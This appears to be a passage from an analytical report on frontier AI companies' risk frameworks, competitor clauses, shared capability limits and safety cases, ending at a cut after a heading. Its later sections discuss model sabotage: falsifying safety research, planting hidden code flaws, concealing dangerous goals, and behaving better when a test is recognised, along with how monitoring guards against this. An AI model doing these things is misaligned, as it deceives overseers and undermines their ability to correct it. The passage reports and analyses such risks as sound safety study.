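The other seven companies range from Microsoft and Amazon to Magic, a small developer of coding models. In 2025, METR and Stelling et al. reviewed the companies' frameworks and quoted the provisions below.

| Company | Provision | What it indicates | Who decides or oversees |
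|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Four risk levels, "informing decisions about appropriate mitigations and deployment" | Capability thresholds that guide a judgement | Designated senior executives |
| Amazon | Above a threshold, the team "will apply appropriate safeguards" | A capability threshold, with "appropriate" left open | Senior executives and lawyers receive the test results |
| NVIDIA | Risk is "likelihood x severity x observability" | A numerical score for risk | Risk management teams that can intervene |
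| Cohere | Staff rate the likelihood and severity of harms from low to very high | A qualitative estimate of risk | Chief scientist, by delegation from the chief executive |
| G42 | Theft of the weights should be "highly unlikely" | A security target with a rough probability | A governance board of four executives |
| Magic | Illustrative capability levels that "would require strong mitigations" | A capability threshold | An internal team runs the tests |
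| Naver | New tests every three months, or after a sixfold rise in performance | A testing schedule, which sets no level of risk | The board or its risk management committee |

NVIDIA and Cohere come closer than most to estimating risk itself, because they consider how likely a harm is as well as whether a model could cause it. But Stelling and colleagues found no sign that NVIDIA connects its score to specific scenarios. Cohere leaves out nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because it considers studies of their likelihood immature. OpenAI's rule that a danger must be measurable also makes poor evidence a reason to exclude a risk.

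No leading Chinese company had published a comparable framework by late 2025. That November, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, looked for one from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai and found none. According to Stelling and colleagues, Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI), MiniMax and 01.AI had promised one at the Seoul summit. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not.

The closest Chinese equivalent comes from a research institute, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. It wrote a risk management framework with Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and applied it in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The assessment covers seven areas of risk, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and uncontrolled AI research. For each danger, it covers the abilities that make it possible, as well as where the model operates and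 where the threat comes from, which a threshold based only on capabilities leaves out.

### How outsiders grade the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers gave each criterion an initial score from 0% to 100%, and two others checked the scores for consistency. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

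Companies scored especially low on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Meta got 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and the others were all below 10%. No company defined its tolerance by combining a severity with a probability, and none described a process for setting it. Meta came first largely because it describes the outcomes it wants to prevent, which earned it 75% on one criterion. That 75% may be generous, because Meta's list of outcomes doesn't show how likely it would allow them to be.

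The study grades what companies wrote, so a company with careful staff but a vague document scores badly. It discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Four of the five best-known developers have since replaced the versions of their frameworks that it scored. The study also reports that no company had set a measurable standard for its safeguards, although xAI's framework already contained the 1-in-20 limit. The Future of Life Institute's comparison records that limit but finds that xAI had not tied it to any scenario or safeguard, which may explain the low mark.

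The institute compared five companies' frameworks with the European Union's code of practice for AI, which calls for clear and measurable thresholds of acceptable risk. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta described their thresholds mostly in words. The institute treats a capability threshold as the limit of the risk a company accepts. Stelling and colleagues treat it as a warning sign and look elsewhere for the company's risk tolerance. Their approach is more informative because the companies release models that have crossed these thresholds.

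The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is a broader ranking that also covers research, governance and transparency. Anthropic came first again. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral received failing grades.

The harshest critique appeared in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute series whose authors speak only for themselves. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer examined five frameworks dating from December 2023 to March 2025 and found that none stated an acceptable level of residual risk or a plan to estimate it. They also object that the companies guard against the dangers they can foresee, when the total risk includes dangers that nobody has thought of. Tests can miss an ability, so when a test doesn't find one, that shows only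 that the testers didn't find it, not that the model lacks it. To show how the companies' wording hides this uncertainty, they rewrote some of the sentences to include it. For example, where Google DeepMind referred to models that "pose risks", they wrote that it should have said models that it assesses to pose risks.

The newer frameworks address some of these criticisms. Meta now counts unbounded risks as Critical, xAI promises a safety margin, and Google DeepMind admits that its assessments will often be partly subjective. The criticism about acceptable residual risk still applies.

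Collman and colleagues want companies to publish a probability for every source of danger, including the unknown ones, and to halt if the total risk exceeds the expected benefits. They expect that honest figures would show the risk is unacceptable. But because the rule weighs risk against benefit, a company that expects enormous benefits could follow it and carry on. In response to a similar objection, they say the purpose of publishing such numbers is to expose them to criticism. That works better for known dangers than for unknown ones, because critics would have little evidence against a company's guess about the unknown ones.

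### Is nuclear and aviation practice a fair standard?

Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark "aspirational" and accept that low scores may be natural in a young industry. xAI argued in its 2025 framework that AI differs from aerospace engineering because nobody can anticipate all the uses of a general-purpose model. The comparison has some merit as a caution, since AI developers have nothing like the accident records that aviation regulators could use to set their limit. Even Britain's nuclear regulator sets no numerical limits for deliberate attacks.

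In Britain's older industries, a regulator sets the risk limit and the operator shows that its plant is within it. AI companies do both in one document, and the lack of a stated limit is partly due to there being no regulator to set one.

The difficulty of predicting what a model will do doesn't excuse weak governance. Banks and nuclear operators have long used risk officers and internal auditors to check managers who are under commercial pressure, and any of the 12 companies could have copied these arrangements. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic had a dedicated executive for these risks, and that seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

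The safety record of other industries can also be a reason to ask more of AI companies. Aviation became safe by learning from crashes, each of which killed a limited number of people. Stelling and colleagues point out that an engineered epidemic or a loss of control over AI might be irreversible, which would leave little chance to learn from the first disaster. Collman and colleagues add that even the worst bridge collapse will not kill a billion people, and that a bridge, unlike an AI system, cannot mislead its inspectors.

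A less demanding standard is what AI companies have already promised. A company that adopted the best existing provision on each of the 65 criteria would score 51%, nearly three times the median. It would score 75% on governance but only 28% on analysing and evaluating risk, which suggests that the methods for setting and applying a risk limit may not exist yet. Companies outside the leading five had the best provision on 24 of the criteria, though ambitious promises about dangerous models may be easier to make for companies that are less likely to build them.

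## May a company accept more risk because its competitors do?

Several companies reserve the right to consider what their rivals have released, and to accept a risk partly because it already exists. They then judge a model by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to a baseline, rather than by its absolute risk. This makes some sense, because withholding a recipe that everyone already has doesn't protect anyone. But the marginal risk depends on the baseline, which the company usually chooses.

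### One model, four baselines

Suppose again that 10 groups a year try to release a dangerous virus. With a company's new model, including its safeguards, each group has a 0.5% chance of success, so the expected number of successes is 0.05 a year. How much of that is due to the model depends on what the groups would have used without it. The figures below are invented.

| Baseline | Chance of success per attempt | Expected successes a year | Added by the new model |
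|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.10% | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| Existing tools, such as search engines and older free models | 0.20% | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| The company's last model | 0.42% | 0.042 | 0.008 |
| A competitor's model | 0.47% | 0.047 | 0.003 |

A company with a limit of 0.01 added successes a year would have to hold the model back under the first two baselines and could release it under the other two.

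The competitor baseline gives the best forecast of what one release will change, but it is a poor way to judge who is responsible for the danger. Suppose two companies sell equally helpful models with no filters, and each model alone would raise the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%. Together they add 0.04 successes a year compared with a world without AI. If either company withdrew its model, the groups would use the other one. Each company can therefore truthfully say that its own marginal risk is zero, even though the 0.04 would disappear if both acted.

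Companies also use different baselines within a single policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare a model with an old baseline, such as the tools of 2021 or a world without generative AI, to decide whether it has reached a threshold for weapons. When they judge its safeguards or the remaining risk, they consider rivals' current models. The old baseline makes a model more likely to reach the threshold, but the companies can then accept its risk more easily by comparing it with rivals' models.

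There may be good reasons to use two baselines. A fixed date stops the threshold from drifting as AI improves, while a decision about safeguards has to account for current conditions. But in standard risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an organisation sets its criteria at the planning stage and judges the risk against them later. A company that leaves the baseline open until it has a finished model can choose whichever baseline suits it.

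### What the clauses permit

OpenAI has the most specific clause. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements on four conditions. It must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, find that the adjustment does not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

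The condition about overall risk matters most. It tests how much risk OpenAI would add, given that the competitor's model is already available. Once a rival has released a model without safeguards, removing a filter may add very little risk, so OpenAI could relax its safeguards a long way and still pass. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival sets a minimum, but that minimum depends on the rival's safeguards, and if the rival has none, almost any filter meets it.

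Anthropic doesn't specify how far it may relax. Version 3.1 of its policy defines "marginal risk analysis" as arguing that its systems' risks are relatively lower in view of those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If Anthropic finds that the risk from the whole industry is high, and relies partly on this argument to go ahead, it must disclose four things:

- what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards
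- how the comparison affected its risk assessment
- any benefits of keeping its models available or advancing the frontier
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. This promise is useful because readers would see both the large figure at the top of the table and the small one at the bottom. However, Anthropic sets no limit on how much marginal risk the board and the trust can approve.

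Anthropic's remaining commitments depend on how its rivals behave. It must delay if it has a clear lead in automating AI research. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has comparable models, or soon will, can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it must match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can. If even one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but it won't necessarily delay.

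Neither duty to delay applies in the most worrying case, in which several companies have such models and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in cases its commitments don't cover, and that it will often have too little information to know which case it is in.

OpenAI needs confirmation about a rival before it may loosen its safeguards, whereas Anthropic needs strong evidence about its rivals before it must tighten them. Williams and Freund describe the same difference between Anthropic's old and current policies. The old policy started from a high level of safeguards and allowed a reduction if competitors fell short. The current one starts from a lower level and requires more if competitors also do more or Anthropic has a clear lead. So when nobody knows much about the competition, which is the usual situation, OpenAI's default is stricter.

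Google DeepMind treats other companies' models and security practices as ordinary factors in the decision, so they can affect it even if no rival has acted recklessly. Version 2.0 of its framework, from 2025, warned more generally that the company's adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

Meta has moved the other way by dropping the requirement that a model "uniquely enable" a disaster to reach its High threshold, so a rival's equally capable model can no longer keep Meta's below that threshold. Meta's limit on the remaining risk also applies regardless of what competitors have released. xAI's acceptance clause does not provide for a comparison with rivals, but it does not forbid one either.

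### Would stopping alone make the world less safe?

The usual defence of these clauses is that a careful developer who stops alone hands the lead to careless ones. Stopping does set a company back. OpenAI says that pausing training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). But what sets a company back does not necessarily harm the public.

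A company's pause harms the public only if a less careful rival is close behind. A three-month pause doesn't give up the lead when the nearest rival is a year behind, and if that rival is just as careful, the pause shifts sales between companies without making anyone less safe. Every developer except the least careful can point to a less careful rival, so the second most careless company can use this argument as easily as the most careful one.

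The argument that holding back a model would push users toward less careful competitors is weaker for deliberate misuse. A determined attacker will choose the least guarded model that can do the job, whether or not a careful company releases its own, so pausing the careful company's model would make few such attackers switch. The company can still argue that releasing its model adds little harm. That may be true, but it doesn't show that holding the model back would be dangerous.

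For accidents, in which a company loses control of its own model, a rival's recklessness is no excuse at all, because one company's accident doesn't replace another's. Suppose that each of five developers independently has a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%

If one developer stops, the chance falls by about one percentage point, to 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%, even if the others carry on as before.

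A defender could reply that the other four would not carry on as before, because the careful developer was making them safer. Amodei makes this case for Anthropic, arguing that well-built AI is among the best defences against carelessly built AI and that Anthropic can start a "race to the top" in which others copy its safety practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He thinks the effect is stronger when Anthropic is in the lead, which is a reason not to fall behind.

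In the example, the fifth developer would have to reduce each of the others' risk by about a quarter, from 1% to 0.75%, just to offset the risk it adds. That is possible, especially if its research solves problems that all of them share. Amodei's recruiting story is evidence that companies copy one another, but not that the effect is this large. The story is also an argument against lowering safeguards to match competitors, since a company that does so is no longer setting a better example for them to copy.

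A pause might also push governments and rivals to act if they took it as the credible warning that Williams and Freund describe. They might not respond, but the case for continuing assumes that they wouldn't.

These claims are also hard to check. A company rarely knows how well a rival's unreleased models perform or how good the rival's internal monitoring is. The company also has an incentive to think badly of the rival, because doing so permits the company to proceed.

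Outside evaluators can learn much more about a company than its competitors can, but they can't always publish what they find. METR's staff had extensive access to Anthropic for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. The redactions are understandable, but they meant that OpenAI, for example, could not use that evidence to decide whether its own competitor clause applied.

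### How small increases add up

Even if every company measures its marginal risk honestly, the total can keep rising. Suppose that the expected number of successful attacks is 0.01 a year, and that companies consider a release acceptable if it adds no more than 10% to the prevailing risk. Five releases follow, each using the whole allowance. The expected number rises to 0.0110, 0.0121, 0.0133, 0.0146 and finally 0.0161, because

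1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61

The risk has gone up by 61%, although nobody approved an increase of more than 10%. After eight releases it would have more than doubled. Each release's risk counts toward the baseline for the next, so later companies are allowed to add more risk than earlier ones. The first company adds 0.0010 successes a year and the fifth adds 0.0015.

The rule doesn't stop the total risk from rising, although real releases won't follow this pattern exactly. A second model may add no risk if it gives attackers the same help as the first, and better vaccines or cyber defences could lower the total between releases.

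An absolute cap would limit the total risk. If the companies agreed to keep the total at or below 0.0125 successes a year, the first two releases could go ahead as planned. The third company would have room for only a third of the risk it meant to add, so it would need safeguards to remove the rest. The fourth and fifth could add no risk unless somebody had lowered the total in the meantime. The cap would keep the final total about 22% below the 0.0161 reached without it.

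It would also be rather unfair, because the companies that released first would use up the allowance. A regulator could divide the allowance in advance, or require the earlier companies to improve their safeguards to make room for the later ones.

The cap looks much worse to a company that follows it alone. If only the third company follows the cap and gives up its release, the other four still raise the total to 1.1⁴ × 0.01, or 0.0146. The third company has lost the whole value of its model to make the total 9% lower than it would have been. Its rivals have also pushed the total over the cap, so the company can't release anything until they reduce it.

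A company could avoid this problem by limiting only the risk its own models add, measured against a fixed baseline such as a world without AI. Its rivals' models would then neither increase nor reduce the risk it could add. Total risk would still grow with the number of companies, but a company that kept to this limit could not use a rival's model to justify releasing a more dangerous one.

### Proposals for shared limits

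Under a shared limit, a company would lose much less ground to competitors by being cautious, and both OpenAI and Anthropic proposed versions of such a limit in late 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, which Anthropic committed to do without waiting for others. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Amodei warned that some coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

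A week or so later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reporting across countries. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for measuring *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model on average gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 8, its perplexity is 8. A lower score means better prediction. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores, although they give competitors a clearer picture of the company's progress.

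*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) summarises a proposal under which each developer would adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, extended the idea to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They proposed limits on how capable it may become relative to humans, which could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. Those abilities are another moving baseline. If they include what people can do with AI tools, each new model would help raise the limit on the next.

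These are capability limits, with a condition about monitoring. They don't specify an acceptable probability of disaster, and perplexity is only distantly related to one. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's scores in reply and offered to collaborate, but pointed out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A developer could stay within the limit and still make its model far more capable at that stage. Kaplan calls the measure an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) adds that OpenAI's scores come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

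Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. This limit is absolute, whatever competitors do. It is hard to reconcile with the Preparedness Framework's competitor clause, which applies to AI self-improvement as well as weapons and cyberattacks. If OpenAI intends the statement as a rule, it will need to narrow that clause.

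Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the limit. Without those details, a company that suspected a rival of cheating would have the same reasons to go ahead as it has now. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself and observes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it down. Slowing the race would tend to keep the leader ahead, which is a reason for someone else to set the limits but not a reason to have none.

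Amodei's embedded evaluators, working inside every company, could confirm that each was keeping to a shared limit without revealing how its models work. A company would then have to show them that a rival had broken the limit before relaxing its own safeguards in response. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify Anthropic's safety practices and monitor figures such as how much of its research AI performs and how it allocates computing power.

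## How much risk do published safety cases and risk reports accept?

Outside evaluators can check a company's decision only if the company writes down its reasons. The most demanding way to do so is a *safety case*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a document in which a developer argues from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer has to overcome a starting assumption that the system is unsafe. Because a safety case covers one system, rather than all of a company's frontier models as a safety framework does, its author has to decide what a phrase like "sufficiently minimize" means for that system.

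### The claim at the top

A safety case consists of a main claim, an argument for it, and evidence for each step of the argument. Its scope specifies who can use the system and how. In a sample case by Buhl and colleagues, the main claim is that a model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk, defined as at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The argument is that the model lacks the abilities it would need to cause serious harm, even if it tried. The evidence includes capability tests, expert opinion on which abilities matter, and forecasts of how much the model could improve within a year through better tools and prompting. If the model improves by more than the case allows for, the developer must write a new case.

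A safety case's top claim contains the risk acceptance criterion. If that claim sets the wrong level of risk, the release could be a mistake even if every supporting test result is correct. The claim also determines what evidence the developer needs.

| Top claim | Evidence it needs | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The yearly risk of a catastrophe is below X | Estimates of how often people will attempt an attack, how often safeguards will fail and how much harm would follow | A route to harm that nobody considered, or an estimate that is too low |
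| The risk is ALARP | The further safeguards the developer considered, with the cost and effect of each | A cheap safeguard that the developer overlooked |
| The model cannot do Y | Tests that bring out the model's best performance | A model that does better with more computing power, or that hides what it can do |

The claim that a model cannot do something is the easiest to test, but it doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. Buhl and colleagues therefore want developers to justify their capability thresholds by explaining why a model below them is safe enough to release, in addition to showing that they followed their own framework.

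Buhl and colleagues' sample safety case, which they offer only as an illustration, claims that a risk is below a very small number and supports this by arguing that the model is unable to cause the harm. Capability tests could hardly support a number that small, and neither could experience. To be 95% confident from a clean record alone that an event happens less than once in 10 million years, a company would need about 30 million years without one. Nuclear engineers can calculate very small probabilities from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but AI developers have no comparable data.

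### What older industries do differently

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries adopted them later. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have borrowed the name and the basic idea but left out much of the method.

Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that AI researchers mostly propose writing a safety case late, to justify releasing a finished model. Engineers in older industries start the safety case when they start the design and revise it until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues give the example of aircraft, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not because the planes didn't crash during tests. For an AI model, those decisions would include changing the training to limit what it learns about weapons.

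Timing also matters for ALARP, because a British operator has to consider every reasonable way to reduce a risk. A company that first writes its safety case after training can compare filters, but it has lost the chance to train the model differently, which might have reduced the risk more for less money.

Feakins and colleagues also find missing steps in the arguments. One published template goes directly from test results to the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no explanation of why the results would show that. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company already wanted to do. Older industries address this by building the case on a risk assessment, which ordinarily includes setting an acceptable level of risk.

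It is less clear how much of this would carry over to AI. Long (2026), a doctoral student among safety engineers at the University of York, writes in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that engineers there usually argue that a system is safe under particular conditions and when people use it as intended. The developer of a general-purpose model can rule out few conditions, and deliberate misuse is one of the main worries. Long doubts that the standard methods can be applied to advanced AI without first solving hard scientific problems. Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, although most practitioners consider them effective.

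The criticism about timing still holds despite these doubts. Before it trains a model, a company can write down what level of risk it would accept, even if the science of AI is unsettled.

### Anthropic's argument about sabotage

Anthropic has published the fullest arguments of this kind. The first were about *sabotage*, in which a model misuses its access inside an organisation and makes a later catastrophe more likely, for example by falsifying the results of safety research. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4 posed a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of sabotage. In February 2026, the *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model, called the risk "very low but not negligible". The two descriptions are so similar that readers can't tell whether the risk had grown.

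Anthropic wrote the second report because its capability threshold was becoming hard to apply. It judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet automate AI research, but Anthropic admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The report therefore relies mostly on how the model behaves. It makes four claims:

- Anthropic's training methods are relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals that it pursues consistently.
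- Anthropic looked for such goals in Opus 4.6 and found no evidence of them.
- Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that kind of search.
- The model's limited ability to reason covertly and carry out long plans would make ambitious sabotage very difficult under Anthropic's monitoring and security.

Anthropic doesn't think any one of the first three claims is enough to rule out dangerous goals. It also considers its case weaker for a model that behaves badly only in unusual situations, because the tests may not include those situations.

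The report's numbers apply to individual parts of its argument. For instance, Anthropic had an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, score the training tasks from 0 to 100 for how much they might encourage a model to seek power, and none of the tasks it managed to score got more than 18. That is some evidence for the first claim, but the scores aren't probabilities, and Anthropic doesn't convert them into a probability of sabotage.

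Anthropic also assesses eight routes by which sabotage could lead to disaster. A model that deliberately did slightly poor safety research would have to do so very often, although each act would be easy. For this route, Anthropic relies mostly on the model's lack of inclination to do it, and rates monitoring as only weak protection. Planting a hidden flaw in the company's code would take few acts but much more skill, so Anthropic gives monitoring more weight. These separate assessments are more informative than the overall rating because a reader who distrusts one kind of evidence can see which routes depend on it.

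### What METR disputed

The evaluator METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its main disagreement was about how likely Anthropic's search was to find bad behaviour if there was any. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected that there was more.

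An example with invented numbers shows how much sensitivity matters. Suppose that, before any tests, there is a 5% chance that a model has dangerous goals. If the tests would reveal such goals 90% of the time, and never raise a false alarm, a clean result reduces the chance to

(0.05 × 0.1) ÷ (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95) = 0.5%

If the tests would reveal them only half the time, the same clean result reduces the chance only to 2.6%, about five times as high. Anthropic's second and third claims therefore depend on each other, because finding nothing is reassuring only if the model couldn't have hidden what the tests were looking for.

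In the full review, METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer can reasonably use that evidence, but Anthropic could not have had it when it decided to release the model. The evidence is also fairly weak for rare events. If major incidents happened once a year on average, six weeks would pass without one about 89% of the time. A few weeks of heavy use are more useful for detecting common problems that might be warning signs.

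### The February ratings

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under its new policy, covers all the company's models and four kinds of danger. The summary rates each kind in words, without a probability.

| Danger | Rating in February 2026 | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by a model | "Very low but not negligible" | The model's observed behaviour, its limits, and monitoring |
| Automated research that speeds up technology dangerously | "Very low" | The model is far from able to automate research fully |
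| Known chemical and biological weapons | "Very low but not negligible" | Safeguards on the stronger models, weaker abilities in the older ones |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" | The model can't yet give enough help |

Anthropic also distinguishes marginal from absolute risk, but it defines absolute risk unusually, as the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. For sabotage, it rates both this risk and the risk that its own systems add as "very low but not negligible". If there were five such developers, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance a year of causing a catastrophe, the industry's chance would be about 1 in 2,000 a year, and the same rating would have to cover both figures.

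The rating for automated research drew the strongest objection. In a separate review in May, METR wrote that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion", citing significant problems with the rigour of the argument and with how Anthropic interpreted its results on model use. A safety case starts by assuming the system is unsafe, so under that standard a reviewer who isn't convinced should say no, even though the conclusion could still be true. Anthropic's policy doesn't give the reviewer that power, and by May customers had been using Opus 4.6 for about three months.

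### How Anthropic counts the benefits

Anthropic judges whether the risk is acceptable separately from the four ratings, near the end of the February report. It believes that its development and release of AI so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test" because they keep the company in a position to do beneficial things.

Anthropic gives nonprofits discounts of 70–75% on some of its products, and more than 10,000 scientists had used its research connectors over the previous 28 days. It has also published methods for making models safer, advised governments, and released data on how AI affects jobs. It argues that working at the frontier gives it credibility on these subjects that it would otherwise lack.

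Anthropic doesn't try to compare the size of these benefits with the size of the risk. It says that it considers current risks low and that the discussion of benefits may have to carry more weight if risks rise, which is a fair reason for keeping that discussion short in February. The more serious problem is that Anthropic counts the value of staying at the frontier, which is much the same whether the next model is fairly safe or rather dangerous, as long as releasing it keeps the company competitive. A test based on that benefit can show why Anthropic should exist, but it is little help in deciding which models to release. Anthropic says that its position isn't something to preserve "at all costs", but doesn't say when it would give that position up.

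### What changed by August

Anthropic's second risk report, in August 2026, raised at least two of its risk ratings. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low. According to a news item on the investment platform Webull, it also rated the risk from automated research as low, up from "very low" in February.

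By then, Claude was writing a large majority of the code Anthropic added to its main codebases. Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. It had become less confident of that judgement because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models.

A test can support an argument from inability, which says that a model lacks a given ability, only while the model still fails the test. Eventually a model will pass, and the company will then need a harder test or a different argument. Buhl and colleagues expected this, and suggested that developers of more dangerous models would have to argue that their safeguards work or that the model won't use its abilities to cause a catastrophe.

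Arguments from safeguards can fail too, since tests of how well a filter resists attack don't show whether it runs on all traffic. The August report also discloses that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on any traffic from its platforms for collecting human feedback. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of them presumably had no interest in weapons. But the filters were still not running on this traffic in February, when Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" and relied on them as one of the main safeguards behind that rating.

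Anthropic published this failure itself. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, Mowshowitz found some of the new information alarming, but his view of the company improved moderately because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected Anthropic to disclose them all. He also wrote that his initial scepticism about the reports had been wrong. This supports the argument that companies will be more candid in a report that can't block a release.

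### OpenAI's safety cases for training

Anthropic's reports mostly cover models that it already uses or sells. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation earlier, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It concedes that a safety case for an AI model is hard to make as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant, because models develop new and complex behaviour as they become more capable.

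This partly answers the complaint about timing by Feakins and colleagues. Bu (卜) describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines. The documentation has to cover how training discourages bad behaviour and how the company contains and monitors the model. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. The case next goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any one of whom can veto the training run. OpenAI should also have a plan ready to pause all affected runs if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case.

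Bu's account doesn't specify an acceptable level of risk, but the vetoes affect the level in practice. If three reviewers would privately accept a 1%, a 0.1% and a 0.01% chance of a serious incident, the run can go ahead only when the chance is 0.01% or lower, because the strictest reviewer would veto anything riskier. When a chief executive decides alone, as under OpenAI's framework for releases, the level depends on one person. But the three reviewers are colleagues chosen by the company, and even the strictest may be lenient.

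In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how these practices fit together. OpenAI contains a model during research, tests its alignment and monitors it closely when staff use it, and adds protection against misuse once the public can use it. It requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The reviews give OpenAI more chances to stop a model, but requiring them doesn't settle how much risk the reviewers should accept. Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case should be about outcomes, because a developer can use the best available tests and follow every step of a procedure, and the system may still be too dangerous.

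In the safety cases that Google DeepMind's framework requires, the top claim is that severe risks are at "an acceptable level", so whoever writes or reviews the case must first decide what that level is.

### What could "very low" mean?

Two people who agree that a risk is "very low" may disagree about its probability by a factor of a thousand. One could reasonably use the words for a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year, and the other for 1 in a million. For a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people, the expected number of deaths is 10,000 a year in the first case and 10 in the second. METR's agreement with Anthropic that the risk from sabotage is very low is therefore less informative than it seems, because neither gave a probability for "very low" when stating that conclusion.

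Ratings in words also make changes hard to interpret. The move from "very low" to "low" between February and August might mean that Anthropic thought the risk had doubled, or that it had risen a hundredfold. Such ratings can't be added up either. In February, Anthropic concluded overall that risks were low for each of its priority dangers, with a caveat about the accelerating pace of AI development, but this doesn't establish that the total risk is low.

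A scale can be rough, so the worry about false precision is no reason to do without one. Anthropic could define "very low" as less than 1 in 10,000 a year and "low" as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and outsiders could then dispute whether a model belonged in its assigned band. Anthropic already does some of the necessary work, because it sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage when choosing which dangers to prioritise.

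### How sure is the company of its own argument?

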